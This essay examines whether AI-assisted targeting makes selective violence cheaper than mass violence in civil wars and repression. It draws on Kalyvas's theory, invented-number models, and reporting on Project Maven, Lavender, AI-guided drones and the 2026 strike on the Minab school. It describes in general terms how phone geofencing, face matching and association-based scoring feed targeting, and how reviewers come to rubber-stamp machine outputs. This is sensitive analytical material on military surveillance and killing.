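# How cheaper selective violence from AI could change civil conflict and repression

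## Why armed groups target individuals or whole communities

Governments and rebels in civil wars use violence against civilians in two broad ways. They kill, jail or abduct particular people for what they think those people have done, or they bomb, burn and massacre whole villages and neighbourhoods. Rulers who put down opposition in peacetime face much the same choice. Targeting individuals takes information, which has usually been hard to get. Artificial intelligence may make it much easier to work out who someone is, where they are and whom they help. How civil war and repression would change if it became easier to kill or arrest a chosen person depends largely on why armed groups strike individuals at some times and whole communities at others. Researchers were studying that question long before the software existed.

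Systematic research on this question goes back at least to 1935, when Donald Greer mapped the executions of the French Revolutionary Terror. Most had taken place in Paris, near the frontier, or in regions in revolt, and Greer concluded that the Terror was more a weapon against dissent than an outburst of intolerance, as the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas recounts in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012). Most research today starts from Kalyvas's book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), which had 6,078 citations by the end of 2023, according to a review essay, *The Enduring Influence of The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2023). The book covers wars in which at least one side wants to govern the people it is hurting, and excludes campaigns to exterminate or expel a population.

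### What "selective" means

An armed actor is a government, rebel group or militia that uses organised violence. Its violence is selective when it harms a person for what it believes that person has done, and indiscriminate when it harms people because of their group or where they live, whatever they did individually. Kalyvas distinguishes the two by whether there is "an intention to ascertain individual guilt". Indiscriminate violence relies on guilt by association instead, and it usually follows some rule. In March 1944, for example, the German occupiers of Greece announced that they would hang three residents of the nearest village after any act of sabotage, unless someone caught the saboteurs within 48 hours or the village could prove that it had tried to stop them.

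"Selective" describes how attackers choose their victims, whether or not they choose correctly. Peru's special antiterrorism courts tried people one at a time for helping the Shining Path rebels, and by the summer of 2000 the state had recognized 1,089 of those convicted as innocent and released them. Some Vietnamese insurgents had the slogan "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly". Selective violence can also kill many people. By one estimate that Kalyvas cites, the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in about fifteen years.

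Outsiders also confuse selective and indiscriminate violence. When Mau Mau rebels attacked the Kenyan village of Lari in 1953 and killed 74 men, many observers described the massacre as indiscriminate. The historian David Anderson later found that the attackers had gone from homestead to homestead targeting the families of chiefs, headmen and militia leaders, and had left their neighbours alone. In the Argolid, the part of Greece where Kalyvas did fieldwork, civilian deaths split almost exactly in half between the two kinds of violence, though the best existing history of the area had left the impression that massacres predominated.

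### The identification problem

A government fighting a rebellion usually has more soldiers, money and weapons than the rebels, but it often cannot find the fighters because they live among civilians, dress like them, and drop their guns in a field when a patrol approaches. Kalyvas calls the difficulty of telling fighters and their helpers from everyone else the identification problem. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of the nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that very few militants were left, but that the government kept half a million men there "because you don't know who they are."

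Fighters are hard to identify partly because they hide, but mostly, on Kalyvas's account, because the neighbours who know them keep quiet out of sympathy or fear. Rebels in turn struggle to identify informers, since any villager may be reporting on them. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to the Germans' own efforts.

An armed actor can get the missing names from physical traces such as photographs and captured documents, through torture, blackmail or bribery, or from people who volunteer them. Kalyvas thought little of physical traces because they took technical sophistication to collect, were hard to interpret and had limited value in contested areas. He thought torture was unreliable and hard to organise outside places the actor already held. His theory therefore rests almost entirely on people who choose to talk. He ranked these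 sources in 2006, and better AI would change that ranking before any other part of the theory.

### Who informs, and where

Kalyvas focuses on collaboration, the help civilians give an armed actor whatever their sympathies, including information, food, shelter and silence. Observers can see collaboration, but war makes it nearly impossible to know which side civilians privately favour. A Vietnamese rice farmer might sit through a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning, and each side would report that his village solidly supported it. Kalyvas argues that collaboration mostly follows territorial control, meaning how far an armed actor can move, stay and protect its informers in a place while keeping its rival out. Villages in Peru's Ene Valley joined the Shining Path after it took the valley in 1988. When the army came back in 1991, the same peasants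 joined the militias that fought the Shining Path.

The most dangerous form of collaboration is denunciation, a civilian's report to an armed actor that names someone as an enemy or an enemy's helper. Some people denounce out of conviction, but many do it over land, debts, marriages or insults. The Germans burned the Norwegian village of Telavaag and deported its men after a woman told them, correctly, that British agents were passing through. She had not received her share of the coffee the agents brought. Many other tips are false. One American officer in Iraq estimated that one in a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out.

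Kalyvas models when it is safe to inform, whatever the informer's motive. Suppose a villager denounces a neighbour to the government and soldiers kill him. In a small place, the neighbour's family can often guess who informed and tell the rebels. Let x be what the villager gains from being rid of the neighbour, y the loss if the rebels kill the villager in return, and q the chance that they do. The villager gains from informing only if x is greater than q times y. With Kalyvas's example values of x = 33 and y = 100, the villager informs only if the chance of retaliation is below about one in three.

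That chance depends on who can reach the village. Where the government is strong and the rebels can barely get in, q is low for anyone informing the government and high for anyone informing the rebels. Where both sides can enter easily, q is high for everyone, so no one informs. Kalyvas compares this standoff to nuclear deterrence.

He then ranks villages from complete government control to complete rebel control and considers what each side would do. Where the government has complete control, informing is safe, but almost nobody helps the rebels because officials can watch people directly and would catch them. Most accusations there are likely to be false, so the government gains little by acting on them, and people eventually stop making them. Where the government dominates but the rebels can still slip in, some villagers help the rebels and others feel safe enough to report them, so the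 government has a reason to kill selectively and the names it needs to do so. In evenly contested villages, many people help one side or both, but neither side can find out who they are. The same reasoning applies to villages the rebels control or dominate, with the roles reversed.

| Who controls the village | Denunciation | Selective violence | Indiscriminate violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, completely | Dries up, since few real helpers of the rebels remain | Little or none | By rebels, if any |
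| Government, mostly | To the government | By the government | By rebels, but less likely |
| Both sides about equally | None, for fear of retaliation | None | Unlikely, since it would push people to the rival |
| Rebels, mostly | To the rebels | By the rebels | By the government, but less likely |
| Rebels, completely | Dries up, since few real helpers of the government remain | Little or none | By the government, if any |

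In a conventional war, the killing happens at the front line. The closest equivalent in a guerrilla war is the area where the two sides have equal control. If Kalyvas is right, that area should be fairly peaceful for civilians, even though it is where both sides most want to know whom to kill.

Selective violence needs an armed group to do the killing and local informers to name the targets, and it happens when it serves the interests of both. This gives local people something close to a veto. In June 1944 German troops arrested men in the small Greek town of Ermioni on suspicion of belonging to the resistance, and an assembly of eighty townspeople met to decide whether to hand over fifteen of them. In a secret ballot, the assembly voted to hand over more than half of the fifteen. Before anyone acted on the vote, a smaller committee sought advice in nearby Kranidi, where the local committee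 had just learned that the Germans had shot six men it had handed over. Kranidi advised Ermioni to free everyone, and it did.

Kalyvas argues that selective violence can deter people from helping the enemy even when many accusations are false, as long as people believe that victims are chosen with reasonable accuracy. They will go on believing this despite many errors if the armed group visibly has local agents and avoids glaring mistakes, and if helping the enemy is secret enough that neighbours cannot be sure a victim was innocent. An Algerian recalled how villagers reasoned about people the nationalist rebels of the FLN had killed as traitors: "they must have been, since the FLN executed them". The historian Peter Hart found that very few of the people the Irish Republican Army (IRA) killed as informers between 1916 and 1923 had informed. British intelligence reached the same view in 1921,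 but still judged the IRA's campaign against informers highly effective.

### How the model has changed

Kalyvas first tested his predictions in Greece and then, with Matthew Kocher, on hamlet-by-hamlet data that the US military had collected in Vietnam, where the results fitted well. The Vietcong used selective violence much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in hamlets that they held completely, that were evenly contested or that leaned toward the government. American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling fell most heavily on hamlets that the Vietcong held completely.

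Kalyvas's 2012 review discusses other cases that fit the model less neatly. Gonzalo Vargas studied the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, where right-wing paramilitaries pushed out two guerrilla groups. The paramilitaries managed to kill selectively in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, because they got their targets' names mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides. Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found that Israel was more likely than the model predicts to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. Rex Douglass found that South Vietnam's government gathered intelligence in contested and rebel-held areas where, according to the model, people should have been too frightened to talk.

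In each case the stronger side got names from places it did not control. It could turn captured or deserting fighters, interrogate large numbers of people, or threaten a whole community until somebody spoke. Kalyvas therefore dropped the assumption that information comes only or even mainly from local denunciations. He also suggested relaxing three others: that armed actors use violence only to stop people from helping the enemy, that every local conflict has two sides, and that rival groups are organised alike and use similar kinds of violence. The first change matters most for AI, because it means that even in the original cases an armed actor with enough resources could partly reduce its dependence on villagers' denunciations.

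In a more recent criticism, Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025, *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*) point out that armed groups choose, and sometimes bargain over, how much of a place to control. A group that expects to do better by fighting its rival than by policing civilians will fight for the whole village, while one that expects policing to work will settle for partial control. Partly controlled villages will then tend to be places where groups already expected violence against civilians to work, so simple comparisons between villages, including Kalyvas's, will overstate the effect of control. Kikuta and colleagues derive this bias from a formal model. The basic link between control and violence may well survive it, but its strength is less certain than the early tests suggested.

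### Why armed actors still punish whole communities

Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence usually backfires in civil war. Shelling a village kills both people who took part in the conflict and people who stayed out of it, often more of the latter, so staying out no longer keeps people safe. A Greek villager remembered a night raid in which the Germans caught only the men with no link to the partisans, because the men with links slept outside the village. Survivors of such attacks are angry, and the rebels can offer them protection and revenge. Kalyvas called this argument a conjecture because nobody had yet compared similar cases, and later tests have had mixed results.

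Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence backfires because frightened civilians can turn to a rival armed group. He allows that it may work for a dictator whose subjects have no such rival to turn to, so his conclusions about civil war may not carry over to peacetime repression. It can also work against rebels who are too weak to protect anyone. In October 1941 German troops shot all 207 male inhabitants of two villages in northern Greece, Ano and Kato Kerdilia, after a new partisan band had killed German soldiers. Men from the surrounding villages formed militias to keep the partisans out, and resistance in the area faded over the winter. Similar German reprisals failed in Yugoslavia that year, and in Greece in 1943 and 1944, when the insurgents were organised.

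Kalyvas (2004), in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, considers four possible explanations for why armed groups keep using indiscriminate violence even though it usually hurts them. One is that it is less common than people think, because massacres are more visible than individual killings. Another is that armies trained for conventional war misunderstand the war they are fighting. But he does not think ignorance fully explains it, because commanders often knew the violence was counterproductive. American military studies warned for years that bombing villages drove people to join the Vietcong, and the bombing continued.

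He gives the most weight to cost in explaining why armed groups punish whole communities. An armed group needs informers, files, interrogators and troops who stay put to find and kill enemies one by one, but it needs to know little more than a village's location to punish everyone there. The German high command told its commanders in the occupied Soviet Union to keep order "not by demanding more forces, but by applying suitable draconian measures". Militaries estimated that killing a single rebel cost them £10,000 in Kenya, more than $200,000 in Malaya and $373,000 in Vietnam.

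Institutions can add to the appeal of indiscriminate violence, even when it is expensive. One American adviser in Vietnam complained that his province had fired half a million dollars' worth of howitzer shells in a month at targets nobody could see, while its whole budget for gathering information was $300. Shelling let South Vietnamese officers look aggressive without risking losses that might get them removed from command. The US Air Force had an interest in believing that bombing worked, and American advisers rotated home after six months or a year, about when they had begun to understand their district.

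Kalyvas thinks these pressures explain why indiscriminate violence starts better than why it lasts. As the damage becomes clear, armed actors should find the money for more precise violence. Even the German army moved partly in this direction. After reprisals in Greece killed more than 1,300 villagers in December 1943, commanders were ordered to go after the actual perpetrators first, and junior officers lost the power to order reprisals. Commanders on the spot often ignored the new orders. The Germans then recruited Greek auxiliaries, who had local knowledge, and the violence became more selective, though Kalyvas warns that more selective violence is not necessarily more accurate.

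### When violence deters: an example with invented numbers

Consider a villager who is deciding whether to carry messages for the rebels. Let D be the risk that the government harms people who help the enemy and N the risk that it harms people who do not. Let H be how bad the harm is and G what the villager gains by helping, in the same units. The threat deters only if

(D − N) × H > G.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the harm from being hit (H) is 100 and the gain from helping the rebels (G) is 5. Shelling hits helpers and non-helpers alike, so helpers' risk (D) and non-helpers' risk (N) are both 2%. Because the difference is zero, shelling does nothing to offset the gain from helping, and doubling the shelling leaves the difference at zero. If the rebels lead their helpers to shelters when the shelling starts, D might fall to 1% while N stays at 2%, making it safer to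 help than not to.

If the government has good informers, the risk of harm might be 20% for people who help the rebels (D) and 0.5% for people who don't (N). The difference is 19.5 points, so the expected penalty for helping is 19.5 and the villager stays home. This can work even if the government is wrong more often than it is right. In a village of 1,000 people with 20 rebel helpers, these risks mean that about four helpers and about five people who had done nothing come to harm. The IRA's campaign may have worked in a similar way, with even worse accuracy.

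The threat also depends on what villagers believe D and N to be. If word spreads that the names come from family feuds, people might estimate N at 16%. The difference then shrinks to 4 points, less than the gain from helping, and the threat stops working even though the government picks its victims the same way as before.

Kikuta and colleagues give a simple model of when an armed actor kills people suspected of helping its enemy. Let p be the chance that a suspect really is the helper, s the actor's loss when a helper goes free, and c the actor's loss, such as reduced support, from killing an innocent person. The actor does better by killing the suspect once p exceeds c/(s + c). Would-be helpers, who gain r if they get away with it and lose 1 if they die, give up once p exceeds r/(1 + r). With invented values of c = 0.2, s = 0.6 and r = 1, the two thresholds are 25% and 50%. Below 25%, the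 actor lets suspects go. Between 25% and 50%, it kills them, but people keep helping the enemy. Above 50%, nobody helps the enemy, so the actor has no suspects to kill.

Kikuta and colleagues assume that the accuracy of identification, p, rises only with territorial control. If software raised it instead, the same algebra would apply, and an actor whose accuracy went from 20% to 40% would start killing people it used to release. Better identification could therefore increase deaths before reducing them, depending on how accurate the armed actor was to begin with.

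Much of the argument about AI depends on three parts of this reasoning. Kalyvas argues that armed actors resort to punishing whole communities mainly because information about individuals is hard to get, so their behavior should change if it becomes much easier to get. Whether precise killing deters anyone depends on who civilians believe gets hurt, and those beliefs can differ a good deal from the real error rate. Armed actors have also depended on civilians to give them names, which allowed a town like Ermioni to refuse.

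## Which steps of finding and killing a person AI makes cheaper

To kill or arrest a particular person, an armed actor collects information about many people, links some of it to a name, judges what the named person does for the enemy, locates them, strikes or makes the arrest, and then checks whether it got the right person. In Kalyvas's theory, most of the difficulty lies in getting the name and judging the person, which is why armed actors depend on neighbours to inform. AI has reduced the labour in every step, but by very different amounts.

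| Step | Who did it before | What software does now |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Informers, patrols, analysts watching video | Marks people, vehicles and changes in images; translates and sorts text |
| Linking records to a name | File clerks, interrogators, captured rebels who knew faces | Matches phones and faces to identities on file |
| Judging the person's role | Informers, intelligence officers | Scores people by resemblance to known members; summarises reports |
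| Finding the person now | Informers, watchers, drone crews | Raises an alert when a phone or face turns up |
| Striking or arresting | Pilots, gunners, soldiers, police | Proposes a weapon; steers a drone over the last stretch |
| Checking the result | Analysts, troops on the spot | Stores images and damage reports |

### Watching the video

The best-documented system of this kind is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in April 2017 with a team of six, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The department had more drone video than its staff could watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

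Lieutenant General John Shanahan, Maven's director, said that analysts stared at screens for six to eleven hours at a time, doing the same work as Second World War photo interpreters (AIwire, 2017). He estimated that they spent 80% of their time on mundane tasks. Analysts usually typed what they saw into a spreadsheet by hand, according to *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (Government Executive, 2017). *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (Trajectory Magazine, 2017) reported that Shanahan did not think it was feasible to add another 1,000 analysts.

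Maven used object detection. People mark the trucks, buildings and figures in many images, and engineers use those images to adjust a neural network, a program that learns from examples, until it can mark the same kinds of things in new images. Maven began with 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project day to day, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

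Project Maven's software worked badly at first. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) that it assessed each still frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off. It also marked everything, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. Later, it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in one older test, compared with 84% for human analysts, and did worse away from the deserts that dominated its training images. It has improved a great deal since then.

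But even a perfect detector of this kind can only show that there is a person in the bushes or a truck on the road, not who the person is.

### From a phone to a name

Connecting a trace to a person used to take a police clerk with a card index, an interrogator, or a captured rebel who could pick out faces. Phones have changed this step more than anything else. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer by Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, illustrates this with an invented story about real techniques. An army suspects its enemy is using a disused community centre. It draws a digital boundary around the building, and software logs every phone that crosses it. When one of the phones sends a text message, the phone company's registration records list its owner as a 30-year-old man called Christo.

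This doesn't require a neighbour to inform on Christo. But the match is only as reliable as the phone's registration, and a man may be carrying a phone registered to his cousin.

Face recognition software can help identify people in camera images. It converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for faces already on file, and returns the closest ones. Other programs follow people from camera to camera by the way they walk or move. Airwars warns that such systems may confuse fighters with people who look like them or take the same routes.

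Much of the saving comes from putting the records in one place. According to CSIS, Cukor said that before these tools analysts spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 sources of data into Maven. Kalyvas dismissed physical traces partly because they took so much skill to collect and interpret. That was reasonable for captured notebooks and aerial photographs, but much less so when most adults carry a phone.

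### Scoring people and reading about them

After identifying someone, the army still has to work out what the person does. Informers and intelligence officers used to judge this from what they knew of the person, but scoring software now makes a statistical guess. Engineers give a program the records of people the army already counts as members of the enemy force, and the program finds what sets those records apart, such as whom the members call, what they post and where they go. It then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the members.

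In the story, Christo scores seven out of ten, and the army treats anyone who scores seven or more as an enemy soldier. The evidence includes six calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks, a fair number of Facebook connections in the enemy army, and three trips past one of its bases. An enemy soldier's brother or barber could easily have the same record. A score based on contacts and routes is closer to guilt by association than to individual guilt, though a computer works out the association separately for each person.

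Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to read and write, have taken over some of the work of translators and junior analysts. Militaries use them to summarise intelligence from several sources and answer questions about it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from video software.

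AI systems make mistakes that a person would have caught. In the Airwars story, the automatic translation of Christo's message contains the words "launching soon", which set off an emergency procedure. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the translator is unavailable. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, including social media posts in the same dialect, and approves the score without reading all of it.

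### Finding the person and striking

Information about where a known rebel is goes out of date within hours. Armies used to rely on an informer who reported in time, or on a team that followed the suspect day and night. A phone can reveal its owner's location for as long as they carry it, and Israel has used a tool to track people in Gaza this way, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*.

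Someone must then choose a weapon. A user of Maven can select a target on the map, compare nearby aircraft or guns by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack on the same screen. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next. The British army tested a similar system, ASGARD, in Estonia in 2025 and said it cut the process from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch.

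Software has also made the weapon itself cheaper to use. The small attack drones common in Ukraine carry a camera, and a pilot steers by the picture. Radio jamming breaks the link between pilot and drone, and a Slovak volunteer who flew such drones for six months came away somewhat disillusioned, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Automatic guidance deals with the worst part of the flight, the last few hundred metres. The software locks on to the image of a vehicle or a person and keeps steering toward it even if the signal drops, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (2026).

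By July 2026 such drones were common along the front. According to Manson, Ukraine produced four million drones of all kinds in a single year. No army could buy nearly that many missiles or train nearly that many pilots for crewed aircraft.

In most of these attacks a person still chooses the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described full autonomy as an aspiration. But in August 2026, Ukrainian officials blamed an AI-guided Russian drone for killing three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and TensorMax's *AI drone attack in Ukraine* (2026) described the drone as fully autonomous.

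### What Maven does now and how much labour it saves

In 2017 Cukor said AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon, but Manson concluded from her reporting that targeting had been the intention from the start. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Its Maven Smart System puts all the feeds on one map. It is a decision-support system, software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to the people who formally decide. Manson's sources counted six points in the decision cycle where a person used to act, and by 2023 or 2024 software was replacing the person at three of them.

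The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in these exercises a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the best-regarded cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped a unit would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour about what to hit and what to leave alone.

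Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill 2026). The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in its 2027 budget.

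Maven's language model has been Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

Maven's largest test was the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Stanley put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could handle around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. If so, Maven can now supply targets many times faster than the United States struck them in Iran, and aircraft, munitions and the time it takes to check targets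 limit the number of strikes.

These numbers come mostly from the Pentagon and its contractors, and Manson cautions that the first day's total need not be due to AI. A bigger problem is that the targets differed from those in a civil war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined radar signals, satellite pictures and intercepted communications to locate enemy positions in Iran. A government's radars and missile launchers are recognisable as such, but guerrillas can look like civilians, and none of the published figures gives the cost of telling them apart. The hundredfold saving in the Scarlet Dragon exercises is good evidence that software has made it cheap to handle targets once somebody has identified them, but much weaker evidence that it has made identifying them cheap.

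### What stays expensive

Software is worst at working out what someone intends. Phone records can show that two men spoke eleven times in a month, but not whether they were planning an ambush. The Vietnamese rice farmer who went along with both sides would be just as hard to classify today, even with a complete record of his movements. Human Rights Watch argues that users trust statistical inferences more than they should, and often can't see on the screen how weak those inferences are.

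Up-to-date local knowledge is also still hard to get, as the worst known error of the Iran war shows. On the war's first day, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, while other estimates put the number of children killed at about 120. The building had once belonged to a military site, but it had been a school since at least 2016, according to the Arab Reform Initiative, and presumably everyone in Minab knew that.

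The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that an American analyst had noticed the change years earlier, but the systems did not share data and the note went unread. Comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison, and that without it reviewers had little reason to doubt the file.

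Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike on the Iranian school. Pentagon investigators also found too much reliance on AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays US press reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, and that Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found staffing cuts had contributed as well.

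These accounts are compatible. People stopped doing a check because they assumed the software did it. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That may well help with buildings, since software can compare two photographs with little effort. It would help less with judgements about people, because there is often no second photograph to compare.

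Checking each target carefully would use up most of the labour that targeting software saves. Suppose software proposes 5,000 targets a day. Officers reviewing names from Israel's Lavender system in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each. At that rate, the whole list takes 28 hours of work, which four people can do in a day. An hour per name is not long for deciding whether to kill someone, but it would bring the total to 5,000 hours and require more than 600 people. An army therefore has a strong incentive to keep the check short, and the habit can form without an order. Manson described an army targeter who started out sceptical and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

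### Better aim and better identification

A precise weapon lands where its user pointed it, whether or not the right person is there. Discussions of "precision" often confuse hitting the chosen location with hitting the right person. Manson's book gives an example from Afghanistan in 2001. An American team was calling in a strike when its device ran out of battery. When the device came back on, it had reset the coordinates to its own position, and the missile hit the team.

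AI has improved aim and identification by different means. Guidance software makes it more likely that a drone reaches the man its pilot selected, but it adds nothing to what the pilot knows about him. If an armed actor already knows who is helping the enemy, better aim helps deterrence by widening the gap in risk between helpers and their neighbours, because fewer neighbours die alongside them. If it is guessing, better aim only reduces the number of bystanders killed alongside the people it wrongly suspects.

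A strike in Syria in 2019 involved both kinds of software problem. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the American raid that killed the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. He says they were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is telling the truth, Maven still correctly detected a vehicle, and the helicopters hit what they aimed at.

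## The view that precise violence will replace mass violence

The hopeful view of AI in civil conflict builds on Kalyvas's argument that armed actors punish whole communities mainly because finding the individuals they are after is expensive. If so, they should stop once AI makes it cheap. Kalyvas thought indiscriminate violence was most likely early in a war, when money and information are short, and on this view AI would make armed actors switch to selective violence sooner. Fewer civilians would die, and insurgents would lose members without gaining recruits angered by shelling.

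### The price argument

To target individual rebels, an army has to pay for informers, analysts and surveillance. Software reduces that expense but leaves the expense of shelling, and the anger shelling later causes, about the same. If targeting individuals becomes cheap enough, even officers who do not care how many villagers die have a reason to choose it over shelling. The argument is attractive mainly because it does not depend on officers becoming more humane or on anyone enforcing the laws of war.

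Here is an example with invented figures. An army wants to remove rebel organisers from a valley. For each organiser killed, shelling uses $50,000 of ammunition and kills 15 other villagers, whose relatives' anger costs the army another $70,000 over the following years. A raid on a named organiser costs $20,000, plus the cost of identifying and finding that person, and kills one uninvolved villager on average.

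| Cost of identifying one organiser | Full cost of a raid | Commander who counts only ammunition ($50,000) | Commander who also counts the backlash ($120,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $170,000 | Shells | Shells |
| $80,000 | $100,000 | Shells | Raids |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | Raids | Raids |

The commander who considers the backlash switches to raids once identifying an organiser costs less than $100,000. The commander who considers only the ammunition budget doesn't switch until it costs less than $30,000. Officers on short tours, like the American advisers in Vietnam, have little reason to consider backlash that their successors will face. But if the cost keeps falling, even the commander who ignores the backlash switches, and the number of uninvolved people killed per organiser falls from 15 to one.

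This argument assumes that the army wants to remove the organisers. If it wants to empty the valley instead, raids will not be the better choice, however easy it becomes to identify the organisers.

The hopeful view also holds that precise violence does more damage to insurgents. Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, applies this reasoning to armed drones. Fighters who fear a strike move often, give up efficient ways of communicating and suspect one another of spying. Recruits stay away, and members have a reason to defect, because leaving the group makes them safer. CISAC's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, a Stanford study based partly on fieldwork, reports that fear of strikes crippled the movement and communication of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban, and that local recruitment did not tangibly rise.

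### Officials and analysts who make the argument

John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, gave the best-known official version of this view in an April 2012 speech that publicly acknowledged American drone strikes on al-Qaeda. In *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy*, Brennan (2012) compared drones with heavy bombs, which kill far beyond their target, and with large armies, whose presence would inflame resentment and inspire more terrorists. He argued that a drone pilot, working in safety and with time to watch, might see bystanders more clearly than anyone else could. As evidence that the strikes were working, he cited documents from Osama bin Laden's compound in which bin Laden wrote of "disaster after disaster" and urged his men to leave Pakistan's tribal regions.

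Brennan was defending his own government's programme and gave no figures for strikes or deaths. WAMC's *John Brennan Delivers Speech On Drone Ethics* (2012) cited independent estimates of more than 250 strikes since Obama took office and around 2,000 people killed, hundreds of them noncombatants.

The most careful case for using AI to spare civilians comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 real incidents. In about half of them, troops had attacked civilians they mistook for fighters. American commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a legitimate target. The measures they introduced between 2006 and 2008 therefore addressed the wrong problem and failed, as more accurate bombs would have.

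Some of these misidentifications happen when a drone crew is following the right vehicle, loses track of it, and starts following a civilian's by mistake. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that would warn the crew when the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one they started with. Other programs would flag people walking into the target area while the operator is zoomed in on the target, or spot a red cross or red crescent. Another would compare new images with those planners had used to estimate the danger to civilians. That kind of check might have detected the school at Minab.

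There is good evidence that this sort of information saves lives, though it comes from analysis by people rather than AI. In 2009 analysts began looking for patterns in the civilian casualties caused by the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, and commanders changed their rules on air strikes and checkpoints in response. Civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year. Having more time before firing can also save lives. CNA describes another case in which a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road, apparently to plant a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to get a better view and saw that the two were children.

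Lewis and Ilachinski do not expect armies to voluntarily buy tools that protect civilians. They found no military that chose equipment for how well it protected civilians. Armies had bought precision weapons to hit targets more effectively, and any lives saved were a by-product. This is a problem for the argument that cheaper precise violence will replace mass violence, because that argument relies on armies' self-interest, and the warnings that would help civilians most also interrupt attacks.

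Retired officers and contractors made this argument again in 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, using a standing list of protected sites and any other data the user adds, such as phone locations. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, said that the effort to kill the enemy first should lead to fewer civilian deaths. The user decides how wide an area to search, which data to include and how many times to check, so two armies with the same software could protect civilians to very different degrees.

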